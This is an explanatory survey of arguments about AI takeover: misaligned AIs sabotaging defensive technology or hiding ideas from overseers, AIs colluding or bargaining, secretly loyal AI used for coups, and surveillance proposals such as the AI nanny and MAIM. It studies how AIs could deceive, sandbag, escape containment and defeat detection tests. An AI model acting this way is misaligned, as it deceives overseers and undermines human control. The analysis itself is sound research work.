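Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have often skipped this weighing by assuming an AI so dominant that it can ignore what would happen if it failed. Such an AI could also get around most of its scruples, because it would have so many routes available that one would probably avoid whatever it dislikes doing.

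### Tools made by the AI they should stop

Gaps in the defences could be deliberate. In *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so the best defensive technology comes from that coalition too. Demski points out that if a technology would block their takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it, or could produce a poor version.

Buterin finds it implausible that people in the scenario have no wearable device that makes medicines and injects them as soon as an infection starts. Kokotajlo would agree if a trustworthy superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. But if every superintelligence is misaligned, he argues, only they can develop the device, and they will sabotage it wherever that serves their plans. Another commenter, Viliam, imagines an AI that designs a virus and then an air filter that stops every virus except that one. Such a filter could pass every test that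 used known diseases.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, doubted that AIs could so easily hold back without being detected. Suppose a company's employees ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts suggest an excellent idea that the AI left out, the employees have some evidence that it is hiding what it knows. They could then retrain it, perhaps removing the misalignment. Davidson doubted that a company would go to this much trouble and was unsure how much it would help, but he was still more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

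Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. He argued that if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would be developing better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory for every company. They aren't doing this, but few people treat that as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they obviously should. An AI could likewise make a show of funding many kinds of defensive projects, except the ones that would stop it. A few employees would become suspicious, but they would struggle to persuade the rest.

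Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, thought the analogy depended on how many people were pushing for change. A few non-profits might have little effect on OpenAI, but most of civil society and the US government together could change a lot. A company whose whole staff wanted defences would have that kind of influence over its AI. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different from the situation he had imagined, in which leaders trusted the AI and worried instead about competitors, terrorists and China.

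So they disagree more about whether anyone in charge would be looking than about what experts could detect. Davidson's test also has a technical limit. It can show that a superintelligence left out an idea that human experts have, but the superintelligence could leave out ideas that no human has had, or hide a flaw in a device that everybody agreed to build. The test would work best on simple equipment such as air filters, if people tested the filters themselves.

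Less capable AIs would find the deception harder. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, notes that misaligned AIs would also have to stop people from discovering how to tell whether an AI is aligned. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that the need to do so might seriously constrain AIs that are only somewhat better than people. While AIs are at that level, people might still get honest help from them, or catch one refusing to give it.

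### Power that merges before the test

An outside supplier could also provide honest help. Buterin's argument relies on the world's second-strongest AI to do this. Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare and deploy countermeasures to any particular attack quickly enough, but he expects no such rival to be left.

In his picture of 2028, the leading companies buy their competitors, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business with better products. Amazing technologies still appear, but nearly all come from the AIs of two companies, the fictional American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. This is his answer to Buterin's complaint that nobody else's defences improve. If the two companies' AIs make a deal, they can exclude the rest of the world.

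The same problem affects Buterin's plan to give politicians their own AI advisers. In the scenario, only DeepCent has AIs that might be capable enough for the job. Those AIs are also misaligned, and American leaders would have no reason to trust a Chinese adviser anyway.

Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick biological attack in *AI 2027*, and that well-prepared countries might prevent a total victory in the first strike. But France, for example, could make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose the war to an army of robots and drones from the factories of the world's two largest economies.

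Finnveden suggests that the US government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different AIs ran different units. Kokotajlo thinks it could but wouldn't, because doing so would slow the race against China, and because officials would by then have spent years becoming more confident in OpenBrain's AIs, which would also be superhuman lobbyists.

Much of this is a forecast about companies and governments, and they could act differently. Competition authorities could block mergers, and armies could insist on several suppliers. Davidson thinks Buterin's view is a reason to oppose merging AGI development into a single project. Kokotajlo also worries about the assumption that the only way forward is to build one aligned AI that dominates the rest. He would prefer governments to regulate AGI development together, and he accepts that defences would have more time to spread if AGI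 arrived later.

Keeping several projects alive helps only if at least one of them has an AI that people can trust. Demski doubts that even hundreds of companies would provide much variety, since they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three do so is less than 1%. If three-quarters of each company's risk comes from a flaw in a method they all use, that chance rises to about 15%, even though each company's own risk is still 20%. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a takeover needs help from another company's AI, that AI is more likely to refuse the more its company's training methods differ.

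### Would AIs deal with each other or with people?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether one AI will dominate is a "hard call". They expect people to lose out even if several superintelligences exist, because the AIs could reach agreements that exclude them.

Peterson and colleagues hoped that rival AIs would restrain one another as the branches of the American government do. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) observes that the US Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might be much better at colluding. One AI might inspect another's mind to check that it was honest, or redesign itself so that others could see it was trustworthy. Two AIs could supervise the construction of a third that represented them both.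 People could not join in, because they could not tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

An AI that robbed people would also not necessarily lose its reputation among other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. European governments fought one another for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

Collusion between AIs faces obstacles, however. AIs from rival companies might be unable to inspect one another, because the companies have little reason to allow it. AIs also need a motive to collude. Carlsmith notes that AIs with the same long-term goals are already on the same side, whereas those with different goals have to make a deal and share the gains. Even copies of one AI might not be allies if each wanted power only for itself. Distance and differences in work might also make collusion less likely.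 Carlsmith finds it comparatively unrealistic to expect direct collusion between a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers and an AI fixing security flaws at a biology laboratory in Indonesia.

Davidson asked why AIs would make deals with each other rather than with people, since any member of a conspiracy could report the others for a reward. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that an AI facing a three-way split of all future resources with two fellow conspirators might prefer to help people defeat them in return for 80%.

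The appeal of that offer depends on how much the AI trusts it. If the AI thinks the conspiracy has a 60% chance of success, its one-third share is worth 20% of everything on average. The human offer is then better only if the AI sees more than a 25% chance that people will win and then honor it.

Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but doubts that this would reliably prevent a takeover. AIs would probably find some way to communicate. People probably would not credibly offer them a large share of all future resources, and doing so would mean giving up much of what people were trying to protect. Once AIs were capable enough, people would also be unable to judge which ones were misaligned when each accused the others.

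Davidson replied that people have some advantages as partners. AIs can communicate with people about as well as they can with each other. People can use courts and contracts to make promises they intend to keep, but an AI planning a coup is already breaking the law and lying, so its fellow plotters have less reason to believe it. Successful revolutionaries often turn on one another for this reason. And if an AI gets most of what it wants from a modest amount of resources, a few people might be able to offer it enough.

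Yudkowsky and Soares would probably put little faith in contracts. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predict that the humans living there would soon hold the real power. Bayesian Investor offers a more hopeful comparison: cats have been quite successful at getting people to feed them, pet them and often provide them with medical care. But cats do not control that arrangement, so humans in a similar position would not be in control either.

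Thane Ruthenis, another participant, went further than Finnveden and argued that people cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they could not enforce it and the AI would betray them when they stopped being useful. If they asked for tools to verify its promises, it would supply tools that did not work. A mathematical proof might not help, because the AI could exploit an error in the program that checks the proof or a predictable mistake in how people interpret the result.

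Finnveden also thought it less than 50% likely that people would make the necessary offers, even if offers would work. AIs might also negotiate badly, but he expected companies to keep making them smarter until they no longer did. He suggested that the AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they would not have to rely on promises. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals and that people might well not be.

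He still thought that an informer might provide evidence anyone could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a company's computers. Conspirators could avoid this by choosing only plans too complicated to explain to people, but they would then have fewer plans to choose from. Davidson's case is therefore strongest while AIs are still weak enough to need simple plans. Carlsmith, who is also more hopeful about deals with weaker AIs, adds that the conspirators could make counter-offers, which might start a "bidding war" and force humans to offer more for an AI's loyalty.

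### Must it take a superintelligence to stop one?

These arguments lead to the hypothesis, which Carlsmith takes seriously, that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from being able to take over. If this is true, people have to rely on an AI as dangerous as the one they fear. That AI might join the one it is supposed to stop, or go rogue for its own reasons. In Carlsmith's example, one company's AI escapes control, people ask another company's AI for help, and the second AI separately turns against them. This scenario doesn't require the two AIs to cooperate, but it does require both to go rogue before people can deal with either.

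He finds the hypothesis plausible because blocking plans beyond human understanding probably takes a lot of work of roughly superintelligent quality. He guesses that even the weakest superintelligence could get through today's best containment measures "like butter". But by the time one arrives, weaker AIs will already have spent time improving security, and it is unclear how large an advantage superintelligence gives over huge numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

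However, having more tools may not make up for their lower quality. In a discussion of Carlsmith's *How might we solve the alignment problem?*, one analogy was that enough four-year-olds can lift anything that one five-year-old can. A commenter replied that some number of five-year-olds could beat any number of four-year-olds. A superintelligence can also copy itself, so the defenders may have to match a population of them.

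The hypothesis would be false if people could get strong enough protection from something other than a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith lists several possibilities:

- **AI that is not an agent, or has only short-term aims.** Looking for hidden access points in a program does not require long-term plans, so a system could be superhuman at it and have no reason to join a takeover.
- **Tools that people can check.** Some technologies may have properties that people can verify for themselves, whoever designed them.
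- **People.** They start with the existing infrastructure and most of the power, and technology might improve their own thinking.
- **Situations that favour defence.** A weaker mind can sometimes hold off a stronger one. The one-time pad is an extreme case.

Each of these could work in some places and fail in others, so the hypothesis might be false for a military communications link and true for a national economy. Carlsmith still expects that, on the default path, people will keep control only if they actively restrict their AIs or the AIs choose not to seize power.

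Kokotajlo, who holds a similar view, concludes that the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy. He thinks it may be all right if some weaker ones are not. He would rather make the world hard to attack than hunt down attackers, but he doesn't think that is always possible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, for example, because they cannot give everyone body armour.

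## The view that existing tools would make a takeover easier

While the optimists and their critics mostly argue about whether existing tools could stop a superintelligence, other writers worry about much weaker AIs. Companies and governments are building systems that watch people, infer their weaknesses, influence them and administer their affairs. An AI that gained access to these systems could use them to control people, even if it wasn't clever enough to invent them.

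How much existing tools help an AI depends on which tasks they cover. Suppose a takeover requires an AI to identify the officials who could stop it, win some of them over, and run a country's payments and policing. The scores below are invented, and 100 is the level of the best human experts.

| Task | Ability needed to build the means | Ability needed to use existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the right officials | 90 | 40 |
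| Win them over | 110 | 70 |
| Run payments and policing | 150 | 60 |

Without existing tools the AI must score 150, because it has to manage every task and the hardest requires that score. With all of them it needs only 70. In general, if task *i* takes ability *bᵢ* to build the means and *uᵢ* to use existing tools, the AI needs the largest value of min(*bᵢ*, *uᵢ*) across the tasks. Profiling and persuasion tools alone would leave the requirement at 150, because the AI would still have to build its own means of policing. Automated payments and policing alone would lower it to 110. A country could therefore add many tools with little effect on the danger before automating one more office increased it greatly.

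### Using a finished tool

Many of the tools for finding and watching people already exist. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts. Even general language models can draw informative conclusions about individuals, though nobody designed them to. Face recognition lets police search far more video than people could watch. Surveillance capacity grows without anyone planning a takeover, because companies have a commercial reason to keep collecting data. They can use it to train better models and to learn more about each customer.

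An AI with access to an existing surveillance system would need only about a junior analyst's skill to find out which of forty officials had money trouble.

A narrow AI tool may be far better than people at its one task. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus that reads a person's email and writes a message that fits the conversation, such as a note about a new version of an article. They think narrow AI might give someone a decisive strategic advantage before general AI exists. They also argue that narrow AIs depend mainly on people, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help control them.

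Automated administration could matter even more. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would remove this limit. For example, a tax office that now examines one return in a hundred could examine all of them, find small errors in most, and prosecute only the government's opponents. Every prosecution might be lawful, and whoever chose the cases, whether a minister or an AI, would have gained a great deal of power without any new law.

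An AI might not have to seize these systems. In a scenario Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand functions to narrow AIs and keep upgrading them until some have general intelligence. People know this is risky, but they continue because the systems are profitable and too much depends on them. A general AI that arrived this way would start with all the access its narrow predecessor had.

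In most of today's systems, a person still has to act on the result. After a face match, for example, an officer has to make the arrest, and that officer can question an absurd order. Existing tools would help an AI most where automation has already removed people from this step.

### Inheriting trust

A trusted adviser may need almost no effort to persuade people of something important, which strangers find hard to do. If a misaligned AI replaced the strategy adviser in Sotala's Google scenario, employees would obey it from its first day.

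*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, describes how individuals could come to depend on an AI in a similar way. An assistant gives correct answers about daily life, which its user can check. The user then starts to trust it more than human friends on questions the user can't check, and lets it summarise the news. The assistant can then change what the user believes by leaving things out. The change doesn't have to be permanent, as long as the assistant remains the most trusted source and the user comes back before the effect wears off.

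An adviser's good record on questions that people can check is weak evidence that it is honest on questions they can't check. If an honest adviser and a treacherous one would both give good advice during testing, even a thousand good answers would not make it more likely that the adviser is honest. The problem could also arise without treachery, because developers who train an assistant on simple customer feedback will tend to produce one that tells people what they want to hear.

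Trust in a single system can also put a whole institution at risk. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. The adviser has no control over soldiers or weapons. A few senior officers hack it to tell everybody at once that a coup has broad military support and has in effect already happened. The plotters then seize the main government buildings without serious opposition. Coups have often succeeded by seeming inevitable, since few people want to resist alone.

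### A small group that needs fewer helpers

People could also use the tools to seize power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, leak a plan or go on strike. Forethought's central argument is that AI could make these people unnecessary. The more of their work machines do, the smaller the ruling group can be, down to a single person.

A head of state might get such machines openly by insisting, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his or her orders. If developers trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A military crisis would make it easier to rush the robots into service.

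The loyalty could also be secret. In Forethought's example, the chief executive of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AIs and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation does the same to its successors, including those that design military systems. By the time the army inspects the systems it is buying, the secret loyalty may be several generations old, and the AIs may be working hard to pass the inspection.

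A group with neither kind of loyal AI in the army might still have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy or weapons design. It could use that AI to take over the army's robots or to secretly build its own force, which might not need to be large. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

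An AI that perfectly served one ambitious person would be enough for a takeover, so the AI would not have to be misaligned. But the plotters might be mistaken about whom their AI served, in which case Forethought expects that the coup could succeed until the AI took power from them. They would have made this easier by replacing the soldiers and officials who might have stopped the AI.

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Nobody could stage a fully automated coup with the surveillance and profiling tools of 2025, but selective prosecution would require far less capable tools. Democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader, is therefore the more plausible danger from tools of modest ability.

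### Why control could be lost early

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people can no longer do much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. This could come long before any AI is powerful enough to dominate the world. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, narrow AIs spread through the economy faster than safety research can keep up, and economic and political pressure prevents a change of course. In another, persuasion tools divide society into entrenched ideological camps that cannot consider the risk seriously.

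AI could become persuasive early because persuasion requires little long-term planning. A conversation lasts minutes or hours, people can report their opinions afterwards, and skilled human persuaders provide examples to imitate. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI in training. It gives a 30% chance that an assistant that strongly filters its user's information will be possible at least a year before AIs can plan strategically over long periods. It gives a 15% chance of the same lead for an AI that can win a wary person's trust while openly admitting that it may be lying. The essay describes these numbers as very made up.

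Events have not supported Kokotajlo's fears about propaganda. In 2021 he wrote a story about the years up to 2026 in which AI propaganda and censorship grew enormously and ideological groups used separate versions of the internet. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this". One possible reason he gave is that technology companies stopped taking political sides as openly as he had expected. Training a chatbot to persuade is also difficult, because the company has to measure whether its users changed their minds.

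Kokotajlo is still very uncertain and thinks the effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted. He argues that a competent propagandist would bias a chatbot only slightly, so researchers should study its effect on users rather than look for outrageous answers. This advice is sensible, but an effect that nobody has measured is not evidence that the tools work. He also doubts that companies are biasing chatbots this way, since no insider has come forward to say so.

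He underestimated ordinary use. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and the real number was much higher. There has been less deliberate mass persuasion than he forecast and more reliance on assistants, so inherited trust looks like the more serious of the two dangers.

Bales thinks disaster might not require a superhuman AI at any stage. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI has insatiable goals. Even then, several harms could make one another worse, because each weakens the response to the others. Suppose hackers steal medical records, a profiling system picks out officials to blackmail, and false stories turn the public against the investigators. The result could be a permanent dictatorship without any AI takeover. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe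 is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out benefits such as better cyber defence, so his argument is little help in estimating how likely it is.

### Rivals with the same tools

Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if others had equally capable AI, and recommends sharing access with many parties for this reason. But it expects access to become less equal because costs are rising, governments may centralise development, and companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A six-month lead may matter little today, but if AI progress became ten times faster, the same lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate.

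Groups with the same software can still have unequal power. A protester and a police force can run the same face-recognition program, but only the police have the cameras, the identity photographs and the authority to arrest people.

Persuasion is more evenly matched, since rival parties can buy the same tools. Their campaigns might cancel each other out in elections but still damage public judgment. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, stronger persuasion would favour ideologies that spread aggressively and keep their followers. People might then avoid outside material for fear that somebody else's AI would manipulate them, which could leave isolated groups that cooperate poorly.

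Competition is therefore a good safeguard against narrow tools and AIs of roughly human ability, if several independent groups have comparable models, data and legal powers. It does much less to restrain a government's use of even narrow tools on its own citizens. If progress was fast, it also would not restrain a superintelligence whose nearest rival was months behind.

### Learning to resist

Another reason for optimism is that people have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulation. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by not being fooled themselves, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to control someone. *Risks from AI persuasion* also cites some modern evidence. The CIA's MKUltra programme had little success finding methods of mind control. People have long been able to fake photographs, but this hasn't caused great harm. Only about 5%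 of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

Institutions can also learn from early attacks. After a fraudster imitates a director's voice, a bank may start calling directors back on a known number before making large payments. A rogue AI that tried the same trick a year later would face the new rule. Clumsy early attacks could therefore make the world safer, as long as people notice them and later attacks are similar. But the attackers would be learning too, perhaps from millions of conversations, and the public would learn more slowly.

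The evolutionary argument applies to brief contact with strangers. Friends and partners probably influence people much more, and an AI companion, tutor or therapist could spend as much time with someone as a friend or partner does. Resistance to persuasion also doesn't protect anyone from surveillance or selective prosecution. And people may come to dismiss every alarming video as fake, including a real one that shows an AI out of control.

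Prior exposure should therefore help most against narrow persuasion tools and roughly human-level AIs that reuse familiar tricks. It is a poor defence against an assistant that people already trust, even one of modest ability. It would help against a superintelligence only if the AI's methods resembled those people had already seen, which is unlikely if the AI can invent better ones.

### An AI that needs no help

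An AI capable enough to take over the world may not need existing cameras or databases. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues similarly that manipulation becomes just one tool among many once an AI can plan strategically at a superhuman level. The essay estimates that persuasion poses perhaps a tenth of the threat posed by more standard alignment failures. It also suggests that about a quarter of the scenarios resembling such failures would involve large-scale persuasion.

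This objection is convincing if the AI is a superintelligence. In the invented table, an AI that scored 200 could do every task whether or not the tools existed. Dismantling the tools would not stop such an AI, though having them might save it time or let it avoid conspicuous work such as installing sensors.

An AI that scored between 70 and 150 could succeed only with the tools. How much this matters depends on how fast the takeoff is. If AIs pass through that range in weeks, there is little time for anything to go wrong before they no longer need the tools. If they take years, many AIs will have abilities in that range. Companions and assistants would also need several years to spread and change society, so trusted persuaders are mainly a danger in a slow takeoff.

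The objection does not apply to coups. However capable AI becomes, a general or a chief executive will always need help from people or machines to run a country.

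## The view that narrow AI should be used to prevent a dangerous general AI

Surveillance and automated policing could help a military leader seize a country. Some writers think governments should use the same tools to stop anyone from building an AI that could take over the world. They doubt that researchers will learn in time how to make a superintelligence safe, or that every company and country will agree not to build one. If they are right, somebody would have to find the dangerous projects and shut them down, and people may be too slow to do this without AI.

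### A nanny with surveillance powers

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel proposed an AI that would keep the world's technology under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence they would welcome. He developed the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), where he said that a nanny might also hold off superintelligence forever.

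The AI nanny would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. Its developers would give it explicit goals and a strong inhibition against changing them or rapidly making itself more intelligent. It would block technologies that threatened its work and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

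Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups can do more and more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor what others develop. He also assumes that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably does good. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this assumption because they thought making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence.

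Their objection is strong because Goertzel's nanny would be a general AI, not a narrow one, with intelligence as far above ours as ours is above that of apes. To explain how it would notice a dangerous invention, Goertzel compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But if that person has misunderstood the job, the chimps cannot correct the mistake. Goertzel admits that nobody has a perfect way to specify the nanny's goals. He would tell it to allow for the possibility that it has misinterpreted them, but he concedes that it might misinterpret that instruction too.

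He is less worried that the nanny would become greedy for power, since he thinks corruption by power is a fact about human psychology. This may be a good reason not to expect an AI with the right goals to turn bad, but it isn't reassuring if the developers gave the AI the wrong goals.

### How narrow AI might win an advantage

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, tries to avoid the objection by using a system without general intelligence. He sees a contradiction in AI safety: powerful AI must exist, because only AI could monitor the whole world for dangerous projects, and it must not exist, because nobody can make it safe. His way out is a narrow AI that gets its power from the data and resources of a state. The plan has four steps:

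1. A state gains a decisive strategic advantage and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a global surveillance system, which Turchin calls AI Police, to control nuclear weapons, biological risks and unauthorised AI research.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it advance slowly by some safe path.

Turchin says that the plan is "not what we recommend", only the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent.

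He thinks the agent would most likely be an intelligence service of a nuclear power, such as the US National Security Agency or its Chinese equivalent. An intelligence service already has money, sensors, skilled mathematicians and huge collections of data. It can also learn from published AI research without publishing its own.

A state would need to combine several narrow AI tools. One might search surveillance records for hidden connections between people, another might work out military moves as game-playing programs do in chess, and others might break codes or design weapons. Together they might locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, find the codes that disable them, or plant malicious software in the systems that launch them. The state could then threaten a first strike that its enemy could not retaliate against, and demand surrender and inspections. Turchin accepts that the state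 might have to demonstrate this ability before anyone gave in.

The advantage might last no more than a year, so the state would have to recognise it quickly. Rivals can make this difficult by being vague about their progress. In 1947, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union claimed that the nuclear secret was no longer a secret, which created doubt about how far it had got. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war.

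Turchin therefore prefers an advantage in information, which makes it easier to tell who is ahead. His example is the bombe, the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher. If the Germans had owned similar machines, they would have realised that their codes were weak and changed them. The Germans kept using the same codes, so the Allies could infer that their side was ahead. But the Allies still needed years of fighting to win, so the example is better evidence that a state can recognise such a lead than that the lead would bring an "almost peaceful" takeover.

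### From advantage to control

An advantage in information would also make the third step easier, because a state that can read its enemies' secrets can use the same system to look for secret laboratories. An AI that was only good at nuclear strategy would be useless for this, so the winner would quickly need another way to find them.

The AI Police would install monitoring equipment in every research centre capable of dangerous work and look for indirect signs of such work elsewhere. Turchin mentions New Orleans, where police used Palantir's software to identify potential criminals from their social connections and then watched them more closely. The AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. However, Turchin worries that a highly centralised system often has a blind spot at its own centre, and suggests that a decentralised system or general transparency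 might avoid this.

Turchin raises most of the best objections to the plan in his paper. A state that conquered the world would probably do so for nationalistic or sectarian reasons, and might continue to underestimate the danger from AI. Corrupt officials could use the system for themselves. Without more advanced AI, the new government might fail to foresee other dangers, but developing it would bring back the problem of controlling AI. Turchin would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee peacefully, though he thinks the committee would need AI Police too.

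Events have also weakened one of his assumptions. When he wrote in 2018, narrow AI was advancing and AGI seemed to lag behind. Companies have since built broad models that can write software, analyse documents and plan. A state that wanted his collection of narrow tools might now start with a general system and restrict it, which could produce the dangerous general AI the project was meant to prevent.

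### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general argument for surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would not keep the secret for long, nobody could remove all the materials, and some people would use the bomb whatever the penalty.

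Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no global body can reliably resolve the gravest conflicts between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

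He considers changing people's motives, but expects this to help surprisingly little. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several factors of ten, how many attackers it would take. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 willing attackers, and that the number needed is between 1 and 10,000 and equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. If *r* attackers remain after some are stopped, the chance that enough are left is log₁₀(*r*)/4.

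| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers left | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 92% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 75% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 1 | Close to 0% |

A police force that stopped 99% of attackers would be exceptional by normal standards but would only halve the risk, so Bostrom calls for extremely effective preventive policing that catches people while they are still preparing. He illustrates this with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of economic output.

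Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance, though other reasons may outweigh it. It supports only the ability to stop acts that a very large majority of people strongly reject, not the policing of unpopular opinions. Governments could build the system in advance and keep it on standby, since a new danger might leave them only hours or days to respond. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and officials see only the information they legitimately need. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

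The amount of surveillance the argument would justify for AI depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. If building one takes an enormous data centre, governments can watch a limited number of buildings and the supply of chips. If it takes one person with a home computer, only something close to the Panopticon would be enough. If the reckless builder is itself a government, watching its citizens does not help. Bostrom thinks problems of this last kind require strong global governance.

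### Watching and sabotaging rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for states to restrain one another without a world government. They argue that a great power cannot safely let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect each power to watch the others' projects and disable any that go too far. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

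A state would start with espionage, for example by reading an AI company's internal messages. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If this didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the site or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these stages clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger war. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

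They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. A specialised AI could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was breaking the agreed limits, whereas a human inspector might learn and leak secrets. Governments would also license the sale of advanced chips and require owners to report each transfer. The chips could transmit their location.

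In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the plan. Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also prevent the attack. The researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides prone to misjudge what they saw.

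Others have raised similar doubts. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the plan in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Even fairly good spies could lead a state to make many mistaken attacks if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough in 5% of the periods that spies report on. The spies notice 80% of the real cases but raise a false alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 reports, 40 would be correct alarms and 95 would be false ones, so a state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the RAND researchers care so much about reliability.

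Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI projects are easy to sabotage because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. This is a reasonable answer to the first RAND objection, which is mainly about physical attacks. A state may not need to bomb hundreds of buildings if it can quietly ruin one training run. But the victim can start again, so sabotage may only delay the project.

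They also argue that faulty intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would at least reduce the confusion. Inspections would, but until states agree to them, a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each false alarm more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion is a usable threshold, and that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. But a small increase in the share of a company's research done by AIs is not as obvious as a power grid blackout. The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too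 little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

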